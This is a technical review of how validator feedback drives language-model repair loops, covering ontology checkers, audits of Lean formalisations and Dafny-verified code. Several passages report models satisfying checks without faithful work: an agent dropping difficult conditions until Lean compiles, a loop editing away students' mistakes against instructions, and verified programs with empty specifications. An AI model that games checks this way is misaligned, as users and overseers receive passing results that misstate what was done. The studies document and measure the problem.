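*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for faulty checks. It turns company manuals into tests for software agents. A language model writes a set of checks and, separately, a formal model of the procedure, and a solver searches for sequences of actions on which the two disagree. A repair loop tries to resolve any disagreements, and a person steps in if it fails. This should catch many mistakes, but the solver can't detect a rule missing from both the checks and the formal model, because it only finds disagreements.

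### Ontologies

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. It consists of classes (such as "red wine"), properties, individual examples and axioms, which are statements such as "every red wine is a wine". A program called a reasoner can derive more facts from the axioms and detect contradictions.

In *NeOn-GPT*, Fathallah, Das and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write an ontology of wine and ran it through three checkers. RDFLib checked the syntax, the HermiT reasoner checked for contradictions, and a scanner called OOPS checked for common design mistakes. The researchers sent each checker's messages back to the model. GPT-3.5 fixed the mistakes that OOPS rated critical or important, but it could not fix the minor ones while keeping the ontology consistent.

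The researchers then compared the result with a well-known wine ontology from Stanford. GPT-3.5's version had fewer classes (39 to Stanford's 77), axioms (387 to 911) and individual examples (25 to 161), but more properties (36 to 14). Not all of these gaps are omissions, because GPT-3.5 worked from a general description of the field and two good ontologies can differ in scope. But none of the three checkers could have reported a missing class, since a smaller ontology can be as consistent as a larger one.

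In the same comparison, the reasoner wrongly classified the Burgundy region as a wine when the researchers ran it on GPT-3.5's ontology. This is a contradiction only if the ontology also states that no region is a wine. OOPS checks for missing statements of this kind, but it apparently did not catch this one.

*VSPO* (2025) addresses a related fault, in which a class has a correct definition in English but axioms that do not match it. Rules and logical inference cannot detect the mismatch because neither uses the English text. The project trained a model to write questions that ontology engineers can use to expose such faults. In its example about the class "herbivore", the trained model wrote a suitable question, but GPT-4.1 did not.

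Other evaluations have relied on people for this step. *On the Use of Large Language Models to Generate Capability Ontologies* (2024) uses a hand-written expected ontology for each machine capability and counts syntax errors, contradictions, invented content and omissions separately. This is thorough and practical for testing a system, but much less practical for daily use, because anyone who has the hand-written ontology no longer needs the model's. NeOn-GPT's successor, described in *Extended NeOn-GPT* (Fathallah, Das and colleagues, 2026), keeps the external checkers for its automatic repairs.

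### When a validator's message is usable

A model can usually act on a message that gives the location of an error, the rule and a possible fix. In an example from Guan and colleagues, VAL's message about the household robot included all three. It identified the second parameter of one condition, the type GPT-4 had used and the type that belonged there. GPT-4 found and corrected the line. The reviewers' comments on missing effects were just as specific, which probably explains why almost every one worked the first time.

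The router messages that failed lacked one of these parts. Batfish's warning about the misplaced commands did not give their correct location. The example of a route that wrongly passed the filter included the filter's name and the correct result, but GPT-4 still had to work out that the tags needed separate rules. It corrected the file once a person told it this. Newer models seem better at inferring what a message leaves out. In the refinery case, the agent found the fault from a test that gave only an expected value and an actual one, though it also had guidance on what to suspect, such as a possible wiring mistake when an output never changes or a possible timer problem when it changes late.

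In controller synthesis, an engineer writes a formal model of a system and its requirements, and software derives a controller that is guaranteed to meet them. The compiler for these models gives terse error messages such as "dot expected", often without the exact location. In *Automatic Syntax Error Repair for Discrete Controller Synthesis using Large Language Model*, Ishimizu, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) planted 32 spelling errors and 39 grammar errors in eight models and asked GPT-4.1 to repair them. They compared a prompt containing only instructions with one that added the grammar rules, a sample model and examples of typical mistakes.

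| Grammar errors | Bare instructions | With rules and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty lines that GPT-4.1 edited | 59% | 90% |
| Edited lines that were faulty | 34% | 70% |
| Faulty lines that it fixed | 57% | 64% |

The extra material helped GPT-4.1 find the errors much more than it helped fix them. GPT-4.1 also tended to rewrite correct lines after several failed attempts. It took an average of 77 seconds per model, compared with 268 seconds for five people, most of whom had experience of the method.

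A repair counted as successful if the model compiled. Ishimizu and colleagues warn that GPT-4.1 could have changed the model's meaning, or deleted a whole block of logic to remove an error. This risk is serious because punctuation determines how the parts of such a model fit together. If a repair changed the meaning, the software would derive a controller with a valid guarantee for the wrong system.

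The number of errors in a message may matter too. LLM4PLC returns one compiler error at a time, because one missing semicolon can cause several later errors that disappear once it is fixed. SemaPLC also starts with the earliest error. The travel planner returns every problem at once, which makes more sense when the problems affect one another, as cost and accommodation do. None of these studies compared the two approaches.

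A suggested fix also needs a reliable source. When Campion reports that a link should have a cost of 1, it takes that number from the original file, so copying it makes the translation more faithful. The schema checker in the incident checklist had no such source for the severity it required.

When the tool cannot suggest a fix, a person can sometimes write the advice once and reuse it. Mondal and colleagues did this for several mistakes that GPT-4 kept making, such as replacing a route's existing tags instead of adding one. They also put an example of the difference between "all of these tags" and "any of these tags" in the opening instructions, but GPT-4 still got the filter wrong, and a person had to correct it.

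## Audits of mathematical statements that a proof assistant accepts

Lean is one of the strictest validators a repair loop can use, because it checks every step of a proof. But someone first has to write the theorem in Lean's language, and language models now do much of this translation. A model that translates only the statement writes `sorry` as a placeholder for the proof, which Lean accepts. Lean then checks that the statement is well typed, but not that it has the same meaning as the English text.

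*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) A faithful translation states that if *f* is continuous on a nonempty compact set, the set contains a point *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in the set. If the model leaves out "nonempty", the statement is false, because an empty set has no such point. If the model swaps the order of "there is an *x*" and "for every *y*", the statement becomes "for every *y* there is an *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)", which is true of any function because *x* can equal *y*.

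Lean accepts all three versions. The error in the version without "nonempty" will at least show up later, when nobody can prove the statement. But the version with the swapped order has a very short proof, so a reader could find a complete, machine-checked proof of the wrong theorem. The English sentence also doesn't say that the set is nonempty, so a faithful translator sometimes has to add an assumption that the author left unstated.

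### An audit of 227 textbook statements

Zhang and colleagues measured how often models make such mistakes. They took 227 statements from four free university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. The books contain no Lean code, and a theorem can have several correct Lean versions, so there were no reference answers to grade against. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the meaning of each statement that Lean accepted. A statement counted as faithful only if both models gave it at least 9 out of 10.

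The main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could draft a statement, search Mathlib (Lean's mathematical library) for names, and run Lean on its attempts. Lean accepted 87.2% of its final statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%.

A human expert then read a random sample of 70 statements that both judges had accepted and confirmed 67 of them. Three blinded reviewers, two of whom had co-written the paper, read all 67 statements that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected. The majority found 13 of these faithful and 54 wrong, and the 54 account for 23.8 of the 29.5 points. Together, these audits suggest that about 30% of the statements Lean accepted from this agent were unfaithful.

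The same three reviewers graded 59 statements from Aristotle, a separate system, and their majority agreed with the automatic test on 54. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other on 76–91% of statements, so the model judges agreed with the reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed among themselves. Using two judges added little, because Gemini accepted 98.7% of what GPT-5.2 accepted.

The next table compares the agent with systems that had one attempt and no tools. People labelled the agent's errors, and two newer models labelled the other systems' errors.

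| System | Accepted by Lean | Accepted by Lean and both judges | Gap, in points | Part of the gap due to translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Herald, trained to translate statements | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Goedel-Prover, trained to prove theorems | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 |

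A system can have a small gap between accepted and faithful statements and still produce few faithful ones. Gemini's gap was tiny because Lean rejected most of its output, and the agent produced more than twice as many faithful statements as Gemini did. Goedel-Prover was the least trustworthy of the five systems, since about two-thirds of its accepted statements were wrong. Many of the one-shot systems' errors were crude, such as writing `True` in place of the theorem.

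### A matrix group that contains only zero

Other errors are easy to miss even for someone who knows the mathematics. One textbook exercise describes a matrix group as a nonempty set *G* of real *n* × *n* matrices closed under products and inverses. The reader has to prove that *G* contains the identity matrix *I*. The usual argument is to take any matrix *A* in *G*, whose inverse *A*⁻¹ is also in *G*, and multiply the two to get *I*.

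The agent's version looks like a word-for-word translation. It assumes that if *A* and *B* are in *G*, so is *AB*, and that if *A* is in *G*, so is *A*⁻¹. It concludes that *I* is in *G*.

The problem is the meaning of *A*⁻¹. Some matrices have no inverse, but a function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib defines the inverse of such a matrix as the zero matrix. If *G* contains only the zero matrix, it meets every assumption, because zero times zero is zero and Mathlib's inverse of zero is zero. But *G* does not contain *I*, so the Lean statement is false. In the textbook, the word "group" excludes this case because every matrix in a group has an actual inverse. A faithful Lean version would have to add that condition.

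GPT-5.2 gave this statement 6 out of 10, Gemini gave it 10, and the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. A reader who doesn't know Mathlib's convention has no reason to object to the statement, and Lean's output doesn't mention the convention.

In another case, the theorem requires a function to satisfy a condition on every loop in a region. The agent's version introduced the loop but never used it, so the condition always held. All three reviewers caught this error, but reviewers missed others that Lean later exposed. Both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted a statement about infinite series that assumed absolute convergence, although the source did not. The majority also accepted a statement that omitted the condition *a* ≤ *b* and was false without it.

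### What Lean's feedback adds

Zhang and colleagues ran the GPT-5.2 agent with every combination of three tools: Lean's feedback, search, and first drafts from Herald. In this table, "faithful" means that both model judges accepted the statement.

| Tools | Accepted by Lean | Faithful | Accepted by Lean but not faithful | Faithful, as share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 9 | 83% |
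| Feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 | 63% |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 29 | 73% |
| Feedback and search | 189 | 132 | 57 | 70% |
| All three | 198 | 131 | 67 | 66% |

Feedback helped a great deal. When the agent had no other tool, it made 90 more statements faithful and lost only 8 that had been faithful before. But of the 149 extra statements that Lean accepted, only 82 were faithful. Someone who relies on Lean's verdict alone would go from 17% wrong statements to 37%. (These shares are somewhat too high, because the judges also reject some faithful statements.)

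This is probably partly because a run stops as soon as Lean accepts the statement. The agent's instructions also include checking the statement's meaning, but no program enforces this. An agent can therefore keep changing a statement and stop at a version that compiles only because the agent dropped a difficult condition.

The mix of tasks probably explains another part. Without feedback, Lean accepted few statements, and those were presumably the easier ones to translate. With feedback, it also accepted harder statements, which the agent is more likely to get wrong even if the feedback itself causes no errors. The experiment also did not include resampling, so the extra attempts may account for some of the gain. The stronger model that Dai and colleagues tested produced far fewer wrong statements among those Lean accepted, with or without error feedback.

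When the agent already had feedback, adding search reduced the number of accepted but unfaithful statements from 76 to 57. This may be because an agent that can look up the right name has less need to rewrite the statement around the wrong one. The number of faithful statements rose only from 127 to 132, because 30 statements became faithful and 25 stopped being faithful.

Longer runs ended in a faithful statement much less often. Across the four set-ups with feedback, 82.9% of runs with one or two steps did so. The share fell to 62.8% for runs of 6–9 steps, 42.0% for 13–18 and 11.5% for 19–24.

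The last figure understates how often accepted statements were faithful, because it includes runs that never produced an accepted statement. Lean accepted no final statement in 111 of the 908 runs with feedback, and most of those runs presumably continued to the limit of 24 steps. If all of them did, 18 of the remaining 46 long runs (39%) produced faithful statements. That is still less than half the rate for the shortest runs.

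Run length is therefore a useful warning sign, and a developer could have a person check every statement that took more than about ten steps. But the correlation doesn't prove that the extra steps caused the errors, because hard statements take more steps and are also easier to get wrong. To separate the effect of extra steps from that of difficulty, someone would have to stop the agent at different points on the same statements.

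### Newer models with an older judge

Zhang and colleagues also tested two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. Lean accepted 94.3% and 96.0% of their statements, a higher share than for the GPT-5.2 agent with all its tools. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's statements, compared with 20.7% of those from its own single attempts.

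This left 54 statements that Lean accepted and GPT-5.2 rejected. No person labelled them. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, reviewed each rejection, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the reviews. On 69 earlier rejections that people had labelled, this procedure had found 47 of the 57 real errors. It classed only 4 of the 54 new rejections as translation errors, and attributed 32 to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to faults in the textbook statement, and 7 to one or both of these causes. One weakness is that Opus was reviewing some of its own work.

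Lean provides evidence that doesn't depend on any reviewer. Given two formal statements, it can check a proof that each implies the other. In ten pairs, GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's version and rejected an apparently identical version from the other model. Lean confirmed that nine of these pairs were equivalent. One of them consisted of two copies of the same text, which GPT-5.2 had graded 10 and 2.

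These results match the earlier formula for the value of a rejection. Giving GPT-5.2 the relevant Mathlib definitions didn't help. Of the 16 statements from the older systems that people had found faithful, it accepted the same 8 with and without the definitions.

The study does not establish how often the newer models are wrong, because nobody audited the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, about 189 for each model. If only 3% of these were unfaithful, the two models would have about 11 errors between them, nearly three times as many as the review found among the rejected statements. Errors like the one in the matrix group, which Gemini graded 10, could remain among the accepted statements. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen the statements in training. Still, the improvement over GPT-5.2 is far too large to be explained by these problems.

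### Corrections that nobody asked for

A loop can also make a translation unfaithful by correcting mistakes in the source. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time to find mistakes in them. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation, so the loop edited the translation until the mistake was gone, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

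Whole proofs have the same problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to write in Lean a wrong proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model returned a proof that used the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but someone who took this as a check of the original argument would wrongly conclude that the argument was correct.

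Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five. The code therefore proves a weaker result there, using a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result from the paper can't rely on Lean having checked it. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper's lemma is wrong.

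When a source statement is faulty, it isn't always clear what a faithful translation would be. Zhang and colleagues found that 18 of their 227 textbook statements were false as written, used an undefined term, or had lost context when they were copied out. For three of the false ones, Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing condition, while GPT-6 Astra translated the error literally. GPT-5.2 accepted the literal versions and rejected the repairs, but on a fourth false statement it accepted the repair and rejected the literal version. Repairing the error and translating it literally are both defensible, but the user most needs a note that the source has a fault, and a loop that returns only a Lean statement has nowhere to put one.

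### Translating back into English

Back-translation is one way to check a Lean statement's meaning without an answer key. A model that hasn't seen the original statement translates the Lean version into English, and a judge compares the translation with the original. Readers who don't know Lean can also make this comparison.

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, compared direct judging with back-translation on three projects that had translated whole textbooks into Lean. In direct judging, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared each Lean statement with the textbook's English. In back-translation, DeepSeek translated the Lean statement into English, and a different model, gpt-oss-120b, compared that translation with the textbook's text. Under both methods, a statement passed if it implied the book's claim.

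| Project | Failed, direct judging | Failed, back-translation | Same verdict from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 42% | 40% | 72.6% |
| M2F | 25% | 26% | 74.7% |
| RepoProver | 18% | 19% | 78.4% |

The failure rates are almost identical, but the two methods disagreed on more than a fifth of the individual statements. For RepoProver, two judges who each failed about 18–19% of statements at random would agree 70% of the time, so the actual agreement of 78.4% is not impressive. The totals may be about right, but a single verdict from either method is weak evidence. (For M2F, most of the "English originals" were descriptions that the project's own model had written, so that row mainly shows whether the model was consistent with itself.)

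Two experts regraded 20 of the direct verdicts on OpenMath, which is Meek and colleagues' own project. They agreed with all ten passes and eight of the ten failures, so the 42% failure rate is somewhat too high. In one of the real failures, the book's definition introduces three quantities, but the Lean version defined only one. In another, a theorem about matrices of any size became seven separate theorems covering only sizes 1 to 7. Other statements added conditions that the book doesn't require, which makes a theorem weaker. OpenMath had no unfinished proofs, so the usual measures of progress did not reveal these problems.

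*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that back-translation into English can also hide a mistake in the Lean code. In the matrix group example, a model that reads "if *A* is in *G*, so is *A*⁻¹" might naturally write "*G* is closed under inverses", which matches the textbook exactly but leaves out the odd definition of the inverse. The same could happen with subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean gives 3 − 5 = 0 but the English would still read "3 − 5".

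### Adding a check on meaning to the loop

Developers can also check meaning inside the repair loop. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalise large bodies of mathematics, finishes a translation only when Lean accepts it and a separate reviewing agent approves its meaning. The agent uses a checklist of common translation errors, which people began writing after seeing the project's early mistakes.

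Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, measured what such a check adds. In their loop, a model rates each statement for missing, wrong and extra content, overall meaning, and style. If the statement fails, the correcting model receives Lean's errors, the ratings and the reasons for them, and a suggested new draft that the system has already run through Lean. The correcting model is instructed to put meaning ahead of compiling, so it shouldn't delete a condition just to make the statement compile.

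In the first test, the system received 300 competition problems with a worked solution to each, and ran for up to five rounds. Qwen3.6-27B wrote, rated and corrected the statements. A different model, Gemma4-31B, then judged each final statement four times, and a statement passed only if Gemma approved it every time.

| Feedback | Accepted by Lean | Accepted by Lean and Sage's own check | Accepted by Lean and the outside judge |
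|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 54.7% | 52.7% |
| Lean's errors | 95.0% | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Lean's errors and ratings of meaning | 96.0% | 93.7% | 77.3% |

Feedback on meaning improved the results by 19 points when measured by Sage's own check, but by 2.3 points, or seven statements, when measured by the outside judge. The loop had mostly made statements more likely to pass Sage's own check, much as the repair loops with a security analyser removed alerts faster than flaws.

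The check was more useful when the translator did not have the worked solutions. Without them, the outside judge accepted 42.7% of statements when the translator received only Lean's errors as feedback, and 50.3% when it also received the check's feedback. Nearly all of the problems were questions, such as "find *n* if 4ⁿ = 64²". A theorem has to assert something, so a translator without the answer can either guess it or write a statement that leaves it out, such as "there is exactly one *n* with 4ⁿ = 64²".

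Sage translates in four stages, with instructions not to guess, and put a concrete answer in 2.7% of its statements. A single-stage version with the same feedback did so in 70.9%. These answers were invented and often wrong. Yet the single-stage version scored higher with the outside judge, at 55.3% against Sage's 50.3%, because the examples in that judge's prompt favour statements with explicit answers. A model that sorted the judge's reasons attributed 76.8% of Sage's rejections to statements that left the answer open, so Sage's score is probably too low.

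Open statements can sometimes be proved without solving the problem. For example, "Find all *x* with property *P*" can become "there is a set that contains exactly the *x* with property *P*", which anyone can prove by naming the set of all *x* with property *P*. Hirtz and colleagues suggest asking for a finite list instead, which forces the prover to write out the answers when there are finitely many.

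On 175 International Mathematical Olympiad problems that no one had formalised before, 60.0% of Sage's first results passed both Lean and the outside judge, compared with 10.3% for Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a model trained specifically for this task. Using a better base model, Qwen3.8-27B, raised the 77.3% in the table to 85.7%.

Sage's weak point is its rater. On 45 drafts chosen to be difficult, the rater agreed with the majority of three human annotators 71.1% of the time. On two public sets with known labels, it was right 85.7% and 88.8% of the time. The published figures imply false-acceptance rates of about 25% on one set and 8% on the other, which limit what the loop can achieve.

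Another option is to train the model to criticise its own work. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a statement, assess its meaning and rewrite it until it judges the statement correct, in one continuous output. They trained a second model on the same data to write each statement only once. On 644 problems from the Putnam competition, a model judge accepted 57.3% of the statements from the self-correcting model and 40.8% from the other. On easier school-level problems, the figures were 87.7% and 82.7%. Human checkers accepted 86.1% of the self-correcting model's school-level statements, close to the judge's figure. About half of the Putnam gain came from extra training that rewarded accurate criticism, since the self-correcting model scored 49.4% without it.

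### Locating errors of meaning

Most judges that check whether a formal statement keeps the original meaning return only a verdict or a score, so a repair loop gets little information about what to fix. To provide more detail, FormalRx sorts errors into 28 types in three groups. Content errors include swapping "for every" and "there is". Constraint errors include a missing condition or a sum over the wrong range. Implementation errors come from Lean's conventions, such as natural-number subtraction giving zero when the result would be negative.

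Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors of each type into correct statements and kept only the altered statements that Lean still accepted. They trained a small model, FormalRx-8B, to give a verdict, name the error type, quote the faulty code and write a correction. The table compares its accuracy on 7,030 test statements with that of the best general model they tried.

| Task | FormalRx-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
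|---|---|---|
| Say whether the statement is faithful | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Name the type of error | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Find the faulty code | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| Correct the statement | 72.9% | 71.4% |

About three-quarters of the test statements contained an error, so a checker that rejected everything would score about 75% on the first task. The results for location and correction are more encouraging. The specially trained model was only slightly better than a general model at these tasks, which suggests that a general model can already supply the kind of message that a correction loop needs. The specially trained model was clearly better at naming the error type, but this is less surprising because it had been trained on this particular list of types.

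Planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make. On ConsistencyCheck, a set of statements with naturally occurring errors, FormalRx-8B gave the right verdict 70.2% of the time. Accepting every statement would have scored about 66%, and GPT-5-mini scored 84.0%. No outside collection labels the type, location or correction of errors, so nobody knows how well FormalRx-8B classifies, locates and corrects naturally occurring ones.

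### Errors in human-written references

To build ConsistencyCheck, the ReForm project had experts in mathematics and Lean review 859 pairs of English and Lean statements from two widely used benchmarks. Specialists had written the Lean statements as reference answers, but the reviewers found errors of meaning in 16.4% of those in miniF2F, which has school-level competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which has university-level theorems.

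Model judges often missed the errors too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the seven that Chen and colleagues tested, with 85.8% of its verdicts correct. It recognised 96.9% of the faithful statements, but its published scores imply that it accepted roughly a third of the unfaithful ones. Gemini was one of the two judges in the audit of 227 statements, which may be why that audit rejected so few of the statements that GPT-5.2 had accepted.

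Faulty references can lower the score of a model that translates the English correctly, because its answer differs from the reference, and raise the score of one that repeats a memorised error. A prover can also fail on a problem because the Lean version is false. Wang and colleagues therefore left both benchmarks out of FormalRx's training data.

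## Audits of programs that a formal verifier accepts

A formal verifier can prove that a program meets its specification for every valid input. The proof guarantees little if the specification is missing, weak or badly translated, a problem that also affects theorem statements in Lean.

### What a verifier proves

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each method (a named piece of a program), the programmer can state preconditions (`requires`), which the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions (`ensures`), which the result must satisfy. Dafny turns the program and its conditions into logical formulas and gives them to an automatic solver. If the solver succeeds, the method finishes without a run-time error for every input that meets the preconditions, and its result meets the postconditions.

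The solver usually needs hints, especially for loops. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that sums the numbers from 0 to *n*, with the postcondition that the result equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The hint, called a loop invariant, is that the running total always equals *i*(*i* + 1)/2, where *i* is the last number added. When a proof fails, Dafny reports which condition it could not prove and where, so its messages suit a repair loop well.

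The next program should return the largest number in a list. It is adapted from an example in *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026).

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

This method incorrectly returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. Dafny accepts it because the postcondition requires only that the result be non-negative. Other postconditions allow other incorrect programs to pass verification.

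| Postcondition on the result *m* | Wrong program that can pass |
|---|---|
| None | Always return 0 |
| *m* is not negative | Always return 0 |
| *m* is in the list | Return the first number |
| *m* is at least as large as every number in the list | Return the largest number plus 1 |
| *m* is in the list and at least as large as every number in it | None |

The postcondition in the code also rules out correct programs, because it requires that the method never return a negative number. The largest number in [−3, −1] is −1, so Dafny cannot verify a correct method. If no input can satisfy the preconditions, every program passes, because the guarantee covers only inputs that satisfy them.

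### Accepted programs with nothing to prove

Vempaty and colleagues ask whether the verifier accepts a program, whether the program's proof refers to the specification, and whether the specification matches the request. Most evaluations report only whether the verifier accepts the program.

To see how much the answers can differ, one audit reproduced a 2025 pipeline in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. The audit drew ten samples per problem from Claude Opus 4.7. A simple program then searched for a postcondition that names something defined in a separate specification file, which takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

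| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted samples with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved that these programs would finish without certain kinds of error, but nothing about what they return. The likely cause is the pipeline's prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original paper. The example in the prompt has no postcondition and lists expected results as run-time checks, which Dafny assumes to be true instead of proving. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" figure, not the pipeline, which did what its designers intended.

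They also caution that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. A postcondition written directly into the method, such as "the result equals 2*x", fails their check even though it is meaningful, while a named condition that is always true passes. This caveat applies to the 3.4% of HumanEval samples that had a postcondition but no reference, but not to the 94.7% that had no postcondition.

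Of all the HumanEval samples, 92.6% passed the standard tests but only 77.4% passed the extended tests, so at least a fifth of the programs that Dafny accepted must have failed the extended tests.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own pipeline, which returns a component only if its postcondition refers to the specification. They ran it on Rust tasks from a version of MBPP and on LeetCode problems from *VeriContest* by Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), a benchmark of verified Rust programs. Among fully verified samples, 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) failed hidden tests on MBPP, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) on the LeetCode problems.

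Weak specifications are only one possible cause of these failures. The compiler from Dafny to Rust may have introduced errors, or the programs may have been too slow. Inefficiency alone can cause many failures. Breen and colleagues compiled 127 verified solutions to easy and medium competition problems into Python and ran the original tests. Only 38 passed, and the other 89 all ran out of time or memory. The specifications generally set no limits on either, so the model could use slow methods that were easier to prove correct.

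Hidden tests also fail to detect poor specifications when the code is correct. Of the 1,545 verified LeetCode samples, 1,316 passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of those (40.7%) had preconditions and postconditions that passed a comparison with the benchmark's own. About a third of the verified samples therefore passed both checks. In the other samples that passed the hidden tests, the code may be correct, but the proof offers less protection than it seems to, because the verifier may also accept a later version that contains a bug.

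### The vericoding audit and later success rates

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use "vericoding" to mean generating verified code from a formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). Models translated many of these from one language to another and used verifier errors to repair their translations. Another model compared the translations with the originals.

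Nine models then tried to write programs and proofs, usually with one attempt and four repair rounds per task. The share of tasks on which at least one model succeeded was 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean.

The researchers inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and each source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. They don't report the total inspected, but the benchmark has 25 combinations of language and source, so it was at most about 125. The 9% is therefore around 11 specifications. These percentages don't describe the whole benchmark, partly because small sources counted as much as large ones. Weak specifications are also easier to satisfy, so they were probably more common among the successes than among all the tasks.

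Later success rates come from other benchmarks and have risen quickly. On DafnyBench, where a model only has to restore missing proof hints, the best reported result in June 2024 was 68%. Bursuc and colleagues later got 89% with Claude Opus 4.1, and Breen and colleagues got 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro in a repair loop of up to 20 attempts.

The rise was steeper on VeriContest, where models receive a specification and a correct program and must write the proof. In tests published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 did best, solving 13.8% of the problems on its first attempt. On a subset of 200 problems, ten fresh attempts solved 20.5%, while up to ten rounds of repair using the verifier's messages solved 48.5%. This is one of the clearest advantages found so far for error feedback over resampling, and it is consistent with the results on Putnam proofs in Lean.

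By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for every VeriContest problem (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). Their company, Asymptotic, makes the verifier, which translates the Rust code and its specification into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. It had tools and up to 40 official checks per theorem, so this result can't be compared with GPT-5.5's single attempt. But the same model was also tested under rules close to the benchmark's own, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 of them on its first attempt and 49 within ten attempts.

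Writing the specification may now be the harder part. When Xie and colleagues asked models to write one from a problem's English description, GPT-5.5 succeeded 57.2% of the time and no other model exceeded 27.3%. Newer models would probably do better, but the October study took its specifications from the benchmark, so it did not test this.

### Changing the program to test the specification

A simple way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose and check whether the verifier still accepts it. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) does this in a way that produces evidence anyone can recheck.

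They call a specification strong if its postcondition allows exactly one result for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some valid input.

DafnyCert first tries to prove that a specification is strong. It writes a small program that calls the method twice with the same input, then has Dafny try to prove that the two results are equal. When Dafny verifies a call, it uses only the method's specification, not its code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification determines the result for each input.

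If that fails, DafnyCert makes many altered versions of the method, called mutants, and keeps those that still verify. It runs them and the original on up to 200 generated inputs, looking for a difference. For example, one method in the data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the entire method with "return 0", and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462. The mutant and this input prove that the specification is weak, and anyone can check them without trusting DafnyCert.

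Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, and it settled 91.3% of them automatically. The researchers handled four more by hand, and an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 settled the remaining 336. In total, 3,323 specifications (85%) were weak. That share is inflated because one of the benchmarks, VeriEquivBench, includes two model-written specifications for each problem, one strong and one supposedly weak.

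Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2%) turned out to be weak. In the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, people had assigned the labels, and 19 of the 185 specifications they labelled strong (10.3%) were weak.

The automatic part took 58 hours of computing time, or about five hours on the team's workstation. The agent cost $0.27 per method. Replacing the whole method with default values, such as 0 or an empty list, used only 0.6% of the mutants but exposed 68.7% of a sample of 431 weak specifications. A developer could easily add this test to a repair loop.

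Silva and colleagues measure how tightly a specification fixes the result, not whether it matches the request. A postcondition that describes the smallest number in a list is strong, but it is wrong if the user asked for the largest. One specification in Dafny-Synthesis had this kind of fault. A weak specification can be deliberate, as when the user wants any route between two cities.

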